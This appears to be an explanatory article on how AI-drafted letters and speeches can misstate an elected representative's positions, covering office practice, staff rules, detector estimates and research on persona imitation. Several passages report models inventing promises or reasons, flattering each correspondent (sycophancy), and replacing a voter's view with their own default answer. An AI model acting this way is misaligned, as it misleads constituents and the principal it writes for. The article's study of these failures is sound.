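# Representational fidelity when AI systems speak for an elected representative

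## How do representatives answer their mail, and where does AI come in?

Representational fidelity is how closely the words issued in an elected representative's name match what the representative believes, has done and is willing to promise. Legislators have more letters to answer and speeches to give than they can write alone, so they employ people to write for them. Staff in the US Congress have ghostwritten speeches for almost as long as Congress has existed, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, staff have used language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next, for a growing share of this writing. A draft can now give, in the representative's name, a position that nobody in the office has considered.

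How much that matters depends on the kind of message. Policy mail answers constituents who want to know, or to change, where the representative stands. It consists largely of positions, and most questions about fidelity arise there. Casework is help for one person with a public service, such as a late pension or a visa, and a bad casework letter does harm mainly by getting facts wrong, leaking personal details or promising something the office cannot deliver. A speech differs from both because the representative has to say it aloud and so at least sees the words. With a public chatbot, such as the one British Labour MP Mark Sewards launched in 2025, no one in the office reads the answer before the constituent does. *Casework Crisis* (Lilly, 2026) reports that policy and campaign messages outnumber casework at Westminster, though casework takes more effort.

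### One email in two offices

Suppose a constituent writes to ask for a vote against a bill that would loosen the rules on pesticides.

In an office of the US House of Representatives, the message usually arrives through a form on the member's website, which asks for a home address so that staff can tell whether the writer lives in the district. An intern or staff assistant opens it in the office's correspondence database, sees that it concerns policy, and tags it with the issue and the writer's position. Offices tally these tags, and staff rely partly on the tallies to judge local opinion, which they often get wrong. The message then goes to the legislative correspondent, a junior aide whose main job is the mail. If the office has a form letter on pesticides, a standard reply for everyone who writes about that issue, the correspondent attaches it, perhaps with a new first line, and the reply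 can go out the same day.

If there is no form letter, the correspondent writes one based on the member's votes, public statements and previously approved letters. A legislative assistant who covers the subject, such as agriculture, checks the substance, and the legislative director or the chief of staff approves the text. Some members read every new form letter, while others read only those on subjects likely to cause trouble. Software then adds an image of the member's signature. The member therefore usually reads a form letter at most once, when it is approved, and the office may send thousands of copies.

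A British MP's office does the same work with a handful of people. When an email arrives at the MP's parliamentary address, an assistant checks that the writer lives in the constituency, because by convention MPs take up only their own constituents' concerns. The assistant then logs the email in a casework system and looks for a standard reply. The larger parties run research services that supply their MPs with template answers, so the first draft may come from outside the office and carry the party's line. The MP or a senior aide approves the reply, which goes out under the MP's name.

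Practice varies a good deal around this pattern. In PoliticsHome's *I use artificial intelligence as an MP*, the Labour MP Mike Reader wrote that he had heard of MPs whose staff draft every email and send it as if the MP had written it, and of others who refuse to answer email and reply only to letters on paper. Nobody seems to know how common each arrangement is. According to a column in PoliticsHome, there is little research on MPs' post, and few studies have followed Frances Morrell's 1977 study of postbags or Richard Rawlings's 1990 analysis of casework. Any statement about how often representatives see the text of replies therefore rests on the accounts of people who have worked in such offices.

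AI can enter at almost every step of this process. A program can sort the inbox, suggest which form letter fits, or polish an aide's paragraph. The stakes are highest when AI drafts the replies. Once a responsible person has read a form letter, that approval covers every reply that uses it. A language model can write a new reply to every email at almost no cost, so a single approval no longer covers them all.

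### What a language model does with a constituent's letter

An aide who wants a draft gives the model an instruction ("write a courteous reply of 200 words in the member's voice"), the constituent's email and, in a careful office, a file of the member's past positions. If the file is too long, a search program picks out the passages that seem relevant and passes on only those. The software joins everything into one text, which the model continues a word or part of a word at a time, at each step computing which continuations are likely given the text so far. If the file records a vote against the pesticide bill, "I voted against" becomes a very likely continuation. If the file doesn't cover the bill, the model will usually still write a fluent sentence, based on the constituent's wording or the political prose in its training data, unless the instruction or its training leads it to leave the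 point open. A reader can't tell from the wording alone whether a recorded vote supports the sentence.

Offices have begun to assemble such files. The Committee on House Administration's *Top takeaways from subcommittee hearing on future of constituent engagement* (2025) quotes a speaker who had helped build and test a chatbot for a member of Congress, loaded with that member's position statements and bill drafts. The speaker argued that tools were getting much better at restricting their answers to those documents, but also recommended giving the tool to staff and having a person answer the public. New Jersey's state government handles calls this way. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a "JDA bot" that holds all his public writing. He uses it to keep track of his positions, not to write his speeches, according to *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love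 AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026). Other offices want to go further. A Democratic aide told The Washington Post that his office had heard of another office getting AI to write in its lawmaker's voice, and was exploring how to do the same by feeding AI his boss's past statements.

### What the rules allow

House staff may use Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for official work. The Senate approved the first three in March 2026, in a one-page memo described in The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. FedScoop reported that each Senate employee can have one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices have chatbots but no authority to use more advanced systems. No parliament has formally approved AI agents, programs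 that carry out a chain of tasks on their own, according to the newsletter Keeping Pace, although lobbyists and advocacy groups already use them to contact Congress.

A House policy from September 2024 requires a manager to approve the use of AI to generate constituent correspondence or draft a member's talking points, The New York Times reports, drawing on a review by POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernising Congress. The rule as reported does not require the member to read anything. House guidance also forbids staff to enter constituents' personal information into AI tools, so they may have a chatbot answer a letter only if they withhold the writer's identity, as The Washington Post explains. An aide can do this with an email about pesticides by deleting the name and address, but it is much harder with a plea about a disability claim, where the personal details are the substance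 of the request. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy*, a model text that offices can adopt, goes further and lists "private email correspondence" among the sensitive material to keep out of AI tools, which on a literal reading would exclude the constituent's email itself. The template also prohibits false statements attributed to the member.

Staff who break the House rules risk suspension, dismissal and even prison, but nobody The Washington Post asked could name a case of formal discipline. Most staff said they did not know the rules, and a former senior Republican aide described his office's practice as "a free-for-all".

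The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and let offices sign up from January 2026. About half the licences are in use. Microsoft's tool has a guardrail that blocks criticism of politicians or parties, so a member who thinks the other party has behaved disgracefully cannot get a faithful draft of that opinion from it. State legislators may have no staff for an AI tool to assist. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time aides, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including constituent email and speeches. One advantage of this arrangement is that the person prompting the model is also the one whose views it has to convey.

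At Westminster, official projects have focused more on managing mail than on answering it. In the summer of 2025 Parliament was running a pilot in which some MPs used Copilot to summarise reports and correspondence, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*. Luke Evans, a Conservative MP who took part, mentioned simple tasks such as condensing briefings and organising social media posts. Reader told the same outlet that many of his colleagues already used ChatGPT daily to draft correspondence and speeches, outside any pilot. In February 2026 a spokesman for the House of Commons Commission, which runs the Commons' administration, told MPs that the Parliamentary Digital Service was looking at technology to "filter, prioritise and manage" their correspondence, according to Westminster Brief. By September the service was testing ways to connect more suppliers'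 casework systems to parliamentary email. Only a limited number of suppliers had this link at the time, according to UK Parliament's *Members' Constituency Work* (2026).

### How much parliamentary speech is AI-written

Letters to constituents are private, so outsiders cannot measure how many of them AI has drafted, but they can analyse speeches, which are public. *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (Smith, 2026) summarises estimates that *The Economist* published in September 2026 of the share of words in parliamentary speeches that are AI-generated: about a fifth in Canada's House of Commons, a similar share in Australia, about a tenth in the British Commons and more than that in the Lords. The Canadian figure counts speech that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged as AI-generated. *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (Ritchie and Baxter, 2026) gives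 that figure as an upper limit, "as much as 20 per cent".

Pangram classifies text by its statistical resemblance to machine writing. Smith, who covers the Canadian Parliament, doubts the result, partly because such detectors make mistakes and partly because Canadian MPs recite so much formulaic material from party leaders' offices and civil servants that their human-written speeches might look machine-written too. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (Allen, 2026) reports a small test of Pangram on 600 extracts from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, with each recent extract paired with one of similar length and type from before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged 43 of the 300 recent extracts and none of the 300 old ones, so its true false-alarm rate on such material is probably below about 1%, far too low to account for the 43. The old extracts included Welsh routine business of the kind Smith has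 in mind, though the habits of Ottawa's speechwriters might still cause false alarms. The share of recent extracts flagged was 14.3% overall, but it rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after the Welsh election that year. The last figure comes from a sample of about 100, so it could be off by about nine points in either direction.

A different detector shows a similar trend in written motions at Westminster. *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) used a classifier from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and found AI-assisted text in around 3.5% of motions in 2022 and around 15% in 2026. The 2022 figure looks high, since ChatGPT was available for only one month of that year. The researchers tested the classifier on motions from 2021 and got one false positive, but that count covers whole texts, and false positives on single passages may account for part of the 3.5%.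 Word counts are even weaker evidence. PoliticsHome found "I rise to speak", a phrase Reader regards as typical of ChatGPT, 601 times in Parliament's record for roughly the first eight months of 2025, against 131 in the same months of 2024. But Parliament did not sit for part of 2024 because of a general election, so 2023 is a fairer comparison. The figure for that year was 227, which makes the rise less than threefold.

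None of these detectors can identify who used the AI or for what. A flagged speech might be an MP's own argument tidied up by a chatbot, or an argument the MP first saw when delivering it, and only the second is a clear concern for fidelity. Detectors may also miss an AI-written speech that an aide has heavily rewritten. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress*, ran the Congressional Record of the last two Congresses through Pangram and found that AI use follows staff as they move between offices. This is consistent with aides, more than members, deciding how the text is produced.

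AI use is sometimes obvious without a detector. In the summer of 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed a summary of a proposed amendment to the defence bill with a chatbot's time stamp and the words "Claude responded" still in its first line. Luna was unbothered and said, "Most staff use it." In July Bill Oliver, a legislator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, read out a chatbot's offer of "a more natural, flowing version" of the passage he was delivering (Beschizza, 2026, *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*). Neither slip misstated a policy, but both show that text can pass through an office, and in Oliver's case be read aloud by the legislator himself, without anyone paying attention to what it says.

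### The mail coming in

The pressure to automate comes largely from the volume of mail. PoliticsHome reports that post to Westminster fell from almost five million items in 2005 to fewer than a million a year now, but email has more than made up for the drop. Reader says he receives over 500 messages a week.

The best recent evidence of the strain on MPs' staff is a 2026 survey that Dr Weinberg, a psychologist at Salford University, ran for the staff's own Wellness Working Group. Respondents estimated that their offices received twice as much email as the year before, according to *The Slop Gap* by Davey (2026), who worked in an MP's office for 18 months. The share who struggled to meet the demands of the job in the time expected rose from under half to 64%. PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs* reports 627 responses, a record for the survey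 but fewer than one for each of the 650 MPs. W4MP's *MPs’ Staff Survey of Well-being 2026* (2026) told prospective respondents that taking part was voluntary, so overstretched staff may have been the keenest to answer.

The reported doubling of mail is one aide's estimate from memory. She told Lilly that an office where she worked in the late 2010s got about 1,000 emails a month and that her current office, most of a decade later, can get twice that. It seems clear that the mail is growing, but nobody collects the figures centrally, so nobody knows how fast.

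Some of the growth comes from constituents' own use of AI. Hollie Wickens, who works for a Labour MP, estimates that about half the emails to the MP's office now involve AI in some form, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload*, which cites *The Guardian*. This figure is only one office's impression. Even before ChatGPT existed, US state legislators answered AI-written emails almost as often as human-written ones. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports a 2020 field experiment in which more than 7,000 legislators received advocacy emails written by students or by the early language model GPT-3. The reply rates differed by less than two percentage points.

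The gap between the time it takes to send a message and the time it takes to answer it is widest for campaign mail. Davey writes that a constituent can send a ready-made message in under a minute, while even a bulk reply to everyone who sent it takes staff hours, and that people then complain that the reply is generic, including some who copied and pasted their own message. Individually worded AI drafts can address that complaint, provided that somebody makes sure the new wording still matches the MP's views.

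## What would make an AI draft faithful to the representative?

A draft reply can get part of a representative's position right and the rest wrong. An invented case illustrates this.

A state legislature considers a bill to cap rent increases for three years. One representative proposes an amendment to exempt landlords who let only one or two homes. The amendment fails, and she votes for the bill anyway. She has never said whether the cap should continue after the three years. A tenant writes to thank her for the vote, complains that landlords are greedy and asks her to support an extension. An aide gives his letter to a language model, which drafts a reply containing the sentences "I strongly support rent control", "I will back an extension" and "I share your concerns".

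| Part of the draft | What she could sign | What would be unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Side taken | She voted for this cap | A claim to favour rent control in general |
| Strength | Support, with a reservation about small landlords | "I strongly support" |
| Reasons | Whatever reasons she gave at the time | A plausible reason that the model made up |
| Record | She proposed an exemption, lost, and voted for the bill | "I won an exemption for small landlords" |
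| Promises | Nothing about an extension | "I will back an extension" |
| Tone | Her usual manner, which may be brisk | Gushing sympathy |

The sentence "I strongly support rent control" is consistent with the representative's vote but misstates her stance, meaning the side she takes and how strongly she takes it. She tried to narrow the cap before voting for it, which makes "strongly" doubtful, and a vote for a three-year cap does not commit her to rent control as a general policy. "I voted for the cap, although I had wanted to exempt small landlords" would be accurate. Adding "because a flawed cap was better than none" would require separate evidence of her reasons. That may well be why she voted as she did, but she may equally have followed her party or traded the vote for something else.

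"I will back an extension" is a different kind of fault, because no research into her views could correct it. A drafter can look up how she voted, but not a promise she hasn't yet made, and sending the letter would make this one. Even if the model had correctly predicted her vote, she might have wanted to stay uncommitted so that she could bargain for the exemption she failed to get last time.

Politicians often write "I share your concerns", which seems safe but changes meaning with the letter it answers. This tenant will take it as agreement that landlords are greedy and that the cap should go on. A landlord who has written to the representative that the cap will ruin him will take the same words as sympathy for the opposite view, and neither man can see the other's letter. "I share your concern about how fast rents are rising" would be fine if she has ever expressed that concern.

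### Matching the voice and missing the position

Researchers who build imitations of particular people divide the task in a similar way. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates what a person says (opinions, memories and reasoning) from how they say it (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure), and scores models on each. The models tested did best on vocabulary and consistency of opinion, and worst on tone and memory. None of the six categories covers promises, presumably because the models were imitating social media users and characters in novels rather than officials accountable to voters for their promises.

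A model can get a person's style right and the content wrong, because different techniques supply the two. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on the person's own writing. Retrieval searches an office's file for passages to give the model, and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two techniques using ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning helped mostly with everyday chat, where style counts, and retrieval helped more with questions about opinions. When asked to choose between big cities and smaller ones, the volunteer chose big cities. The model with fine-tuning alone replied that it was a tough one and that both had their appeal. Seven acquaintances ranked the replies by how plausibly they came from the volunteer, and on average they placed this non-answer slightly above a retrieval-based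 reply that leaned towards big cities. This was one question and the margin was narrow, but it illustrates how a reply can sound like a person without giving their position.

Guo and colleagues also showed the replies to five strangers who had only a short profile of the volunteer. The strangers picked one model's replies more often than the volunteer's own, while the acquaintances picked the volunteer's own most often. Most constituents are likewise strangers to their representative. So even if a letter sounds just like her to the tenant, that is almost no evidence that it gives her views.

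People who know the representative may not be much better at judging a draft by how it sounds. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had a model impersonate one of the researchers in live chats with that researcher's friends and colleagues. The friends and colleagues picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not enough to show that they could tell the difference. The chats were about problems such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so they tested manner far more than opinion. The same worry applies to *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025), which describes models that each draw on the tweets from one member's official account. Tweets are a good source for a member's public voice, but an office has little reason to tweet about an amendment that failed. A model that drew only on the representative's tweets might therefore miss that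 she wanted to exempt small landlords.

How much of the voice does a faithful draft need, then? Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give a formal answer for a related case. They consider a group whose members' statements go into some procedure that produces an outcome, and ask when a model may stand in for a member. An exact clone would have to produce every utterance *u* in every situation *x* with the same probability as the person:

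m(u | x) = p(u | x)

where p is the person's behaviour and m the model's. Jarrett and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, consider this too strict in one way, since some features of what people say make no difference to the outcome. It is also too lax in another, since small mismatches can compound over several exchanges. They propose to measure the gap in results instead:

gap = the maximum, over τ and Q, of L( E[Q(ω) | p, τ], E[Q(ω) | m, τ] )

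Here τ is the procedure, ω the outcome, Q a way of valuing outcomes, E the expected value, and L a measure of the gap between the two expected values. If the gap is zero, replacing the person with the model doesn't change anyone's expected results, even if the two sound very different.

The outcome of a letter is harder to define than the outcome of a group decision, but it surely includes what the tenant comes to believe about the representative and what he expects her to do. By that test, the word "strongly" matters, although it looks like a question of style, and a coldness that she would never show a constituent might matter too. Whether she would have signed off with "kind regards" hardly matters. Jarrett and colleagues concede that content and style can seldom be cleanly separated.

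### When the sources disagree

So far the representative has had a single position for the draft to match, but in practice her position record (the votes, statements and approved letters from which a drafter works out what she thinks) may contain conflicting evidence. Suppose her party campaigns for permanent rent control, she told a tenants' meeting last month that the cap was working well, and she has privately told her chief of staff that she regrets the vote.

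The record of her vote is the firmest of these facts, but it shows only how she voted. *Voting and decisions*, which explains how the British website TheyWorkForYou presents MPs' voting records, acknowledges that MPs sometimes vote for things they disagree with to be team players. A reluctant vote counts as much as an enthusiastic one. Parties do not formally publish their voting instructions, so the record alone won't show whether an MP was following orders. Some decisions leave no individual record. The Commons approved the 2050 net zero target in 2019 without a recorded vote, so no record could support a letter in which an MP claimed to have voted for it.

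The representative's latest public statement is better evidence of what she thinks now than an earlier vote or speech, though she made it to a room full of tenants and may have tailored it to them. If it differs from her earlier position, a faithful draft mentions both, since a constituent may care that she has changed her mind.

The party line is the easiest source to find and often a good guess at a representative's position. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had models predict how 710 members voted on 47 proposals, and found that a member's national party was the most useful information for predicting votes. Their best model scored 0.793 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.666 for always predicting the most common vote. But a constituent who writes to a particular representative may want to know where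 she differs from her party, which party material doesn't show. A draft can safely use that material to describe the party's position if it attributes the position to the party.

Her private regret is probably closest to what she really thinks, but she has chosen not to publish it, and a draft that revealed it would be a serious breach of confidence. The draft can keep the regret private without contradicting it. It can say "I voted for the cap", which is true whatever she feels about it now, but "I am proud to have voted for the cap" would be false.

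These choices resemble a question that Gabriel (2020) asks about AI systems generally in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*: what should they align with? Gabriel distinguishes six targets. A system that aligns with *instructions* does what it is told, sometimes absurdly literally, so that "write something supportive about the cap" yields "I strongly support rent control". One that aligns with *expressed intentions* does what the person meant, which here is probably to write a friendly letter that commits her to nothing new. *Revealed preferences* are those shown by behaviour, and a drafter who works from her votes relies on them. Gabriel points out that many different preferences can explain the same behaviour, and that behaviour is a reliable guide only to choices people have faced. She may have voted for the bill out of party loyalty or because she thought it barely worth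 passing, and she has never had to vote on an extension.

The remaining targets are further from anything she has said. Her *informed preferences* are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Her *interests* are what is good for her, which for a politician includes winning the next election. A draft written to serve her interests might well promise the tenant an extension and the landlord an exemption. *Values* concern what the system morally ought to do, by the standards of an individual or a society, and would normally rule out such a draft. Expressed intentions seem closest to what fidelity requires. If so, her votes and statements are evidence of what she intends, and values limit what a drafter may do for her. This roughly follows Gabriel's preference for principles that combine a person's direction with moral constraints.

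A model asked for a representative's informed preferences, meaning what she would conclude if she thought the matter through, may give its own view instead. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with invented American voters. In one condition, models predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. In the other, they estimated how well a "yes" or a "no" would serve that voter in the short and long term, and voted for whichever scored higher. Where experts broadly agree, as on cutting carbon emissions, giving more weight to the long term moved votes towards the expert view. On contested questions, it moved them towards the model's default answer, the one it gave when it had no voter to represent. For GPT-4o, agreement with the default rose from 63% to 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

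These results come from older models and made-up voters, and a model might stay closer to a politician with a long public record. Still, rent control is the kind of contested question on which the model's reasoning could replace hers. If the office wants to know what she would conclude after thinking it through, it should ask her to do that.

For ordinary letters, it is mostly enough to use each source only for the kind of claim it can support and to refer real conflicts to a person. Software could help find the conflicts. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a system with a separate AI agent for each lawmaker, which citizens could use to look for contradictions between speeches and votes. An office could run the same check before sending a letter.

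### When there is no position

She has no public position on the extension. The office can leave the question out, send a holding reply or let the model guess.

A reply that covers the vote and omits the extension contains nothing false, but the tenant asked about the extension and, after a warm paragraph about the cap, may well take silence for a yes. The representative might want to say nothing about the extension until tenants and landlords have negotiated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes political theorist Suzanne Dovi's argument that representatives can serve constituents through absence as well as presence, and absence in Dovi's sense includes saying nothing. But the representative should make that choice herself, rather than have it result from the model skipping a question.

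A holding reply admits that there is no answer yet, and it needs careful wording. An aide can check "I have not taken a public position on an extension", but "I have not made up my mind" is a claim about the representative's thoughts and may be untrue, since she may have decided months ago and told nobody. "I will look carefully at any proposal" is a small promise, and "I have noted your views" is true only if somebody notes them. A holding reply that gets these points right is accurate and responsive, although the tenant may reasonably find it unsatisfying.

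If the AI guesses the representative's position, the letter will be the most satisfying to read but the least reliable. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, given no record of a person, correctly stated their preferences 1.2% of the time when those preferences ran against stereotype. The questions were open-ended and about everyday matters such as dining, so the figure would not apply to a yes-or-no question about rent. Models would probably still have trouble with positions that run against stereotype, because a model with no information about someone has to rely on what is typical of similar people.

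Giving a model information about a person doesn't necessarily make its imitation accurate. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies in which models received more than 500 of each participant's survey answers. The models' answers to other questions correlated only weakly with the participant's own, at 0.20 where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) finds that imitations of individual people had more ideologically consistent policy views than the people themselves, linking conservatism more tightly to opposition to regulation. Kreutner and colleagues tested how well models predicted legislators' votes. About 6% of the real votes were abstentions, but the best model almost never predicted one. A model is therefore likely to misjudge a politician who backs a cap but wants an exemption and hasn't decided about an extension.

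A guess can still be useful inside the office, where the model might draft one reply in favour of an extension and one against, and the representative can choose between them. The office then adds her choice to the position record, so later letters on the subject don't need a guess. Until she chooses, only the holding reply answers the tenant without attributing to her a position she hasn't taken.

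### What theories of representation ask of a draft

Political theorists have mostly studied the relationship between voters and the people they elect. They often treat the voters as the principal, the person or group on whose behalf someone else acts, and the representative as the agent. The letter adds another relationship, in which the representative is the principal and an aide or a model writes for her. Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting for someone from portraying someone as something, which helps separate the two relationships. The representative acts for her constituents, while the letter portrays her to one of them. It can portray her accurately even if she serves them badly. The theories also explain why constituents need this portrayal, and so which parts of it matter most.

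Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774) is the classic defence of the representative as trustee. After a colleague endorsed binding instructions from voters, Burke replied that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. He said that their wishes should carry great weight but could not dictate a vote. A trustee's letter therefore has to give her own view and her reasons, including parts that the tenant won't like, such as her worry about small landlords. Burke promised the voters "respectful frankness of communication" and told them that they did not want a flatterer. According to an editor's note to the speech, his independence caused so much discontent in Bristol that he withdrew from the poll in 1780.

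On the rival view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates most strongly with James Madison, the representative is a delegate who follows her constituents' expressed preferences. A delegate answers to the whole constituency, and the tenant is only one member of it, so this view doesn't justify a draft that agrees with whoever has written in. A delegate's letter would give the tenant and the landlord the same explanation of what she understands the district to want and how she found out. Agreeing with each correspondent is closer to what AI researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe.

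Few representatives fully fit either description. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, whose argument the Encyclopedia summarises, splits the old opposition into three separate questions: whose good the representative pursues, whose judgement she relies on, and how much the threat of losing her seat influences her. She might trust her own judgement on housing law and still aim only at the good of her district. Putting "she is a trustee" into a prompt would therefore give a model very little information about how she will approach the extension.

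Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the usual starting point for modern work on the subject, describes four views of representation. The formalistic view concerns how representatives gain authority and how voters can take it away. On this view, someone with the right to speak for the representative must approve an AI-drafted letter, and the letter must give voters a true record to judge her by. The symbolic view concerns whether people accept her as standing for them, so a prompt and courteous reply may do some good even if it contains little. The descriptive view concerns how far she resembles her constituents, so a draft in which she writes "as a renter myself" would fail badly if she owns her house.

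Pitkin's fourth view, substantive representation, means acting in people's interests. It leaves the representative free to act independently, provided that she remains responsive to what people want. Correspondence helps her do that partly because she can learn from it what constituents want. If the reply thanks the tenant for his opinion but nobody has passed it on or even counted it, the reply only appears responsive, however accurately it describes her position.

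*Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) describes four forms of representation found in modern democracies, and each makes a different part of the letter important. In promissory representation, voters judge a representative by whether she keeps her campaign promises. A promise invented by the AI is particularly damaging here because the tenant could later fairly accuse her of breaking it. An anticipatory representative looks ahead to what voters will approve of at the next election. The AI therefore needs to explain her case well enough for the tenant to assess it by then, rather than guess at what would please him today.

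A gyroscopic representative, in Mansbridge's term, acts on her own principles and experience, and voters choose her because they trust the kind of person she is. Her reasons matter most to these voters, and the failed amendment may be the most informative fact in the letter. Surrogate representation covers people outside her district, such as a small landlord elsewhere in the state who regards her as an ally. He can't vote against her and may never get a letter from her, so he depends on her taking the same position no matter who asks.

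Mansbridge has also argued, as the Encyclopedia explains, that accountability means giving an account of what one has done and why, as well as facing punishment at the polls. Most replies to policy mail give a brief account of this kind. That is good grounds for treating invented reasons as a serious fault, even when the draft states the representative's position and vote correctly.

### Whose letter is it?

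A representative's approval of a draft can settle what she promises and what position she takes in public, but not what she privately thinks or what she has done. Suppose she reads "I strongly support rent control", knows that it overstates her view, and approves it because her district has far more tenants than landlords. By signing, she makes it her public position, and others may hold her to it. She can likewise adopt a promise that a model drafted. But if the draft says she won an exemption that she didn't win, her signature doesn't make that true. She also can't waive fidelity entirely, because her constituents have a stake in it too. A tenant who reads the letter may use it to decide how to vote, so how far a drafter may help her overstate her support is also a question of honesty towards constituents.

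In a legislator's office, the person typing the instructions is usually an aide, who may have views of his own. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses whether an AI system should align only with its user's goals or also with those of other people it affects. If the aide types "tell him she'll back the extension", a model that simply follows instructions will write the promise. But the representative is still the principal, because the promise binds her and she will have to answer for it. The aide's instruction is only evidence of what she wants. It is good evidence if he has just come from a meeting where she decided to back the extension, and poor evidence if he is an intern who favors rent control. The model receives the same words in both cases and usually can't tell which it is.

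The office can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what aides may settle on their own. An aide could choose the length and wording of a reply and restate positions the representative has already taken. Anything new, especially a promise, would go to her or to someone she has authorised to decide. Under that rule, the aide could tell the tenant about the vote and the failed amendment without asking anyone, and could add that the representative has taken no public position on an extension. He would need her answer before writing anything more definite.

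## How faithfully do human staff already speak for representatives?

Suppose an aide replies to the tenant, "Most people in our district support the rent cap, and so do I." This makes one claim about constituents and another about the representative, and the aide can be right about one and wrong about the other. Researchers have mostly studied the first kind of claim, by asking staff what the public thinks and comparing their answers with polls. Hardly anyone has compared the letters staff write with what their bosses think.

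Staff errors about constituents' opinions still affect fidelity. A letter may cite local opinion as the representative's reason for a vote, and she may have formed her view partly from what her staff told her about constituents' wishes.

### What staff believe about their constituents

The most detailed evidence comes from *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, by Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018). In August 2016 they emailed the top policy staff in every House and Senate office, usually the chief of staff and the legislative director, and got answers from 101 people in 91 offices. The 9.6% response rate is low but fairly normal for Congress, where many offices forbid staff to take surveys. Democratic offices supplied 54% of the respondents but employ only 43% of senior staff.

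Each aide used a slider to estimate what percentage of people in the member's district or state would agree with each of five policies that had recently come up in Congress: background checks for all gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide, repeal of the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), more spending on infrastructure and a higher minimum wage.

To measure constituents' opinions, the researchers mainly used a national survey of about 50,000 people. That is little more than a hundred people, on average, in each of the 435 House districts, too few for a reliable local estimate. They therefore used multilevel regression and poststratification, a method that estimates how opinion varies with people's characteristics and where they live, then weights the results by the makeup of each district. For carbon limits, they used published estimates produced in the same way. An earlier check against local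 polls had found those estimates accurate to within about seven points. Of the aides who answered the question on carbon limits, 72% missed by more than seven points.

Most of the errors overstated support for conservative positions. Support for background checks ranged from 73% to 95% across districts, and 91% of aides underestimated it. 78% of aides underestimated support for carbon limits. Nearly all Republican aides underestimated support for infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage, and Democratic aides tended to do the same by a smaller margin. The parties split only on Obamacare, where every Democratic aide underestimated support for repeal and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. According to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, Republican aides overestimated support for the conservative side by 20 to 49 points, depending on the issue. Democratic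 aides did so by 5 to 11 points, except on Obamacare, where they overestimated support for the law by 24 points.

The aides were also bad at telling one district from another. Of the ten combinations of party and issue, only two showed a statistically significant link between aides' guesses and their constituents' opinions. Both were among Democrats, on the minimum wage and on repeal. Republican aides from districts keen on carbon limits gave much the same range of answers as those from lukewarm districts.

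The aides were probably thinking of everyone who lives in the district, not just voters or supporters. All 18 senior staff whom the researchers later interviewed took the question to mean residents. Nationally, likely voters held almost the same views on these issues as all citizens, and on carbon limits the aides' guesses did not match the views of the member's own partisans either. It is harder to answer the objection that people make up some poll answers on the spot. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues take no view on how well considered the public's opinions are. An aide might have good grounds for giving such opinions little weight, but a letter telling a constituent that the district opposes background checks would still be false.

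### Why the guesses go wrong

Aides whose member was at risk of losing knew their constituents no better than other aides did. Republican aides on guns were the exception, but even those who expected their member to win by only two points were off by about 43 points. Veteran aides also guessed no better than newcomers. On average, respondents had worked for their member for about five years and in Congress for nine.

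On all five issues, aides who favoured a policy thought it more popular than aides who opposed it did, by margins ranging from 17 points on infrastructure to 36 on guns. Psychologists call this egocentric bias, the tendency to use one's own beliefs as a guide to what others believe.

Contact with interest groups may also have affected accuracy. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups made larger errors. So did aides whose members took a larger share of their campaign money from the industries concerned, and aides from places with weak unions. Most of the business groups in the survey were conservative and most of the mass-membership groups were liberal, so the data can't show whether a group's type or its politics matters. On four of the five issues, at least half the people in every district took the liberal side, so an aide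 who listened mainly to liberal groups would have tended to score well whether or not those groups knew anything about the district.

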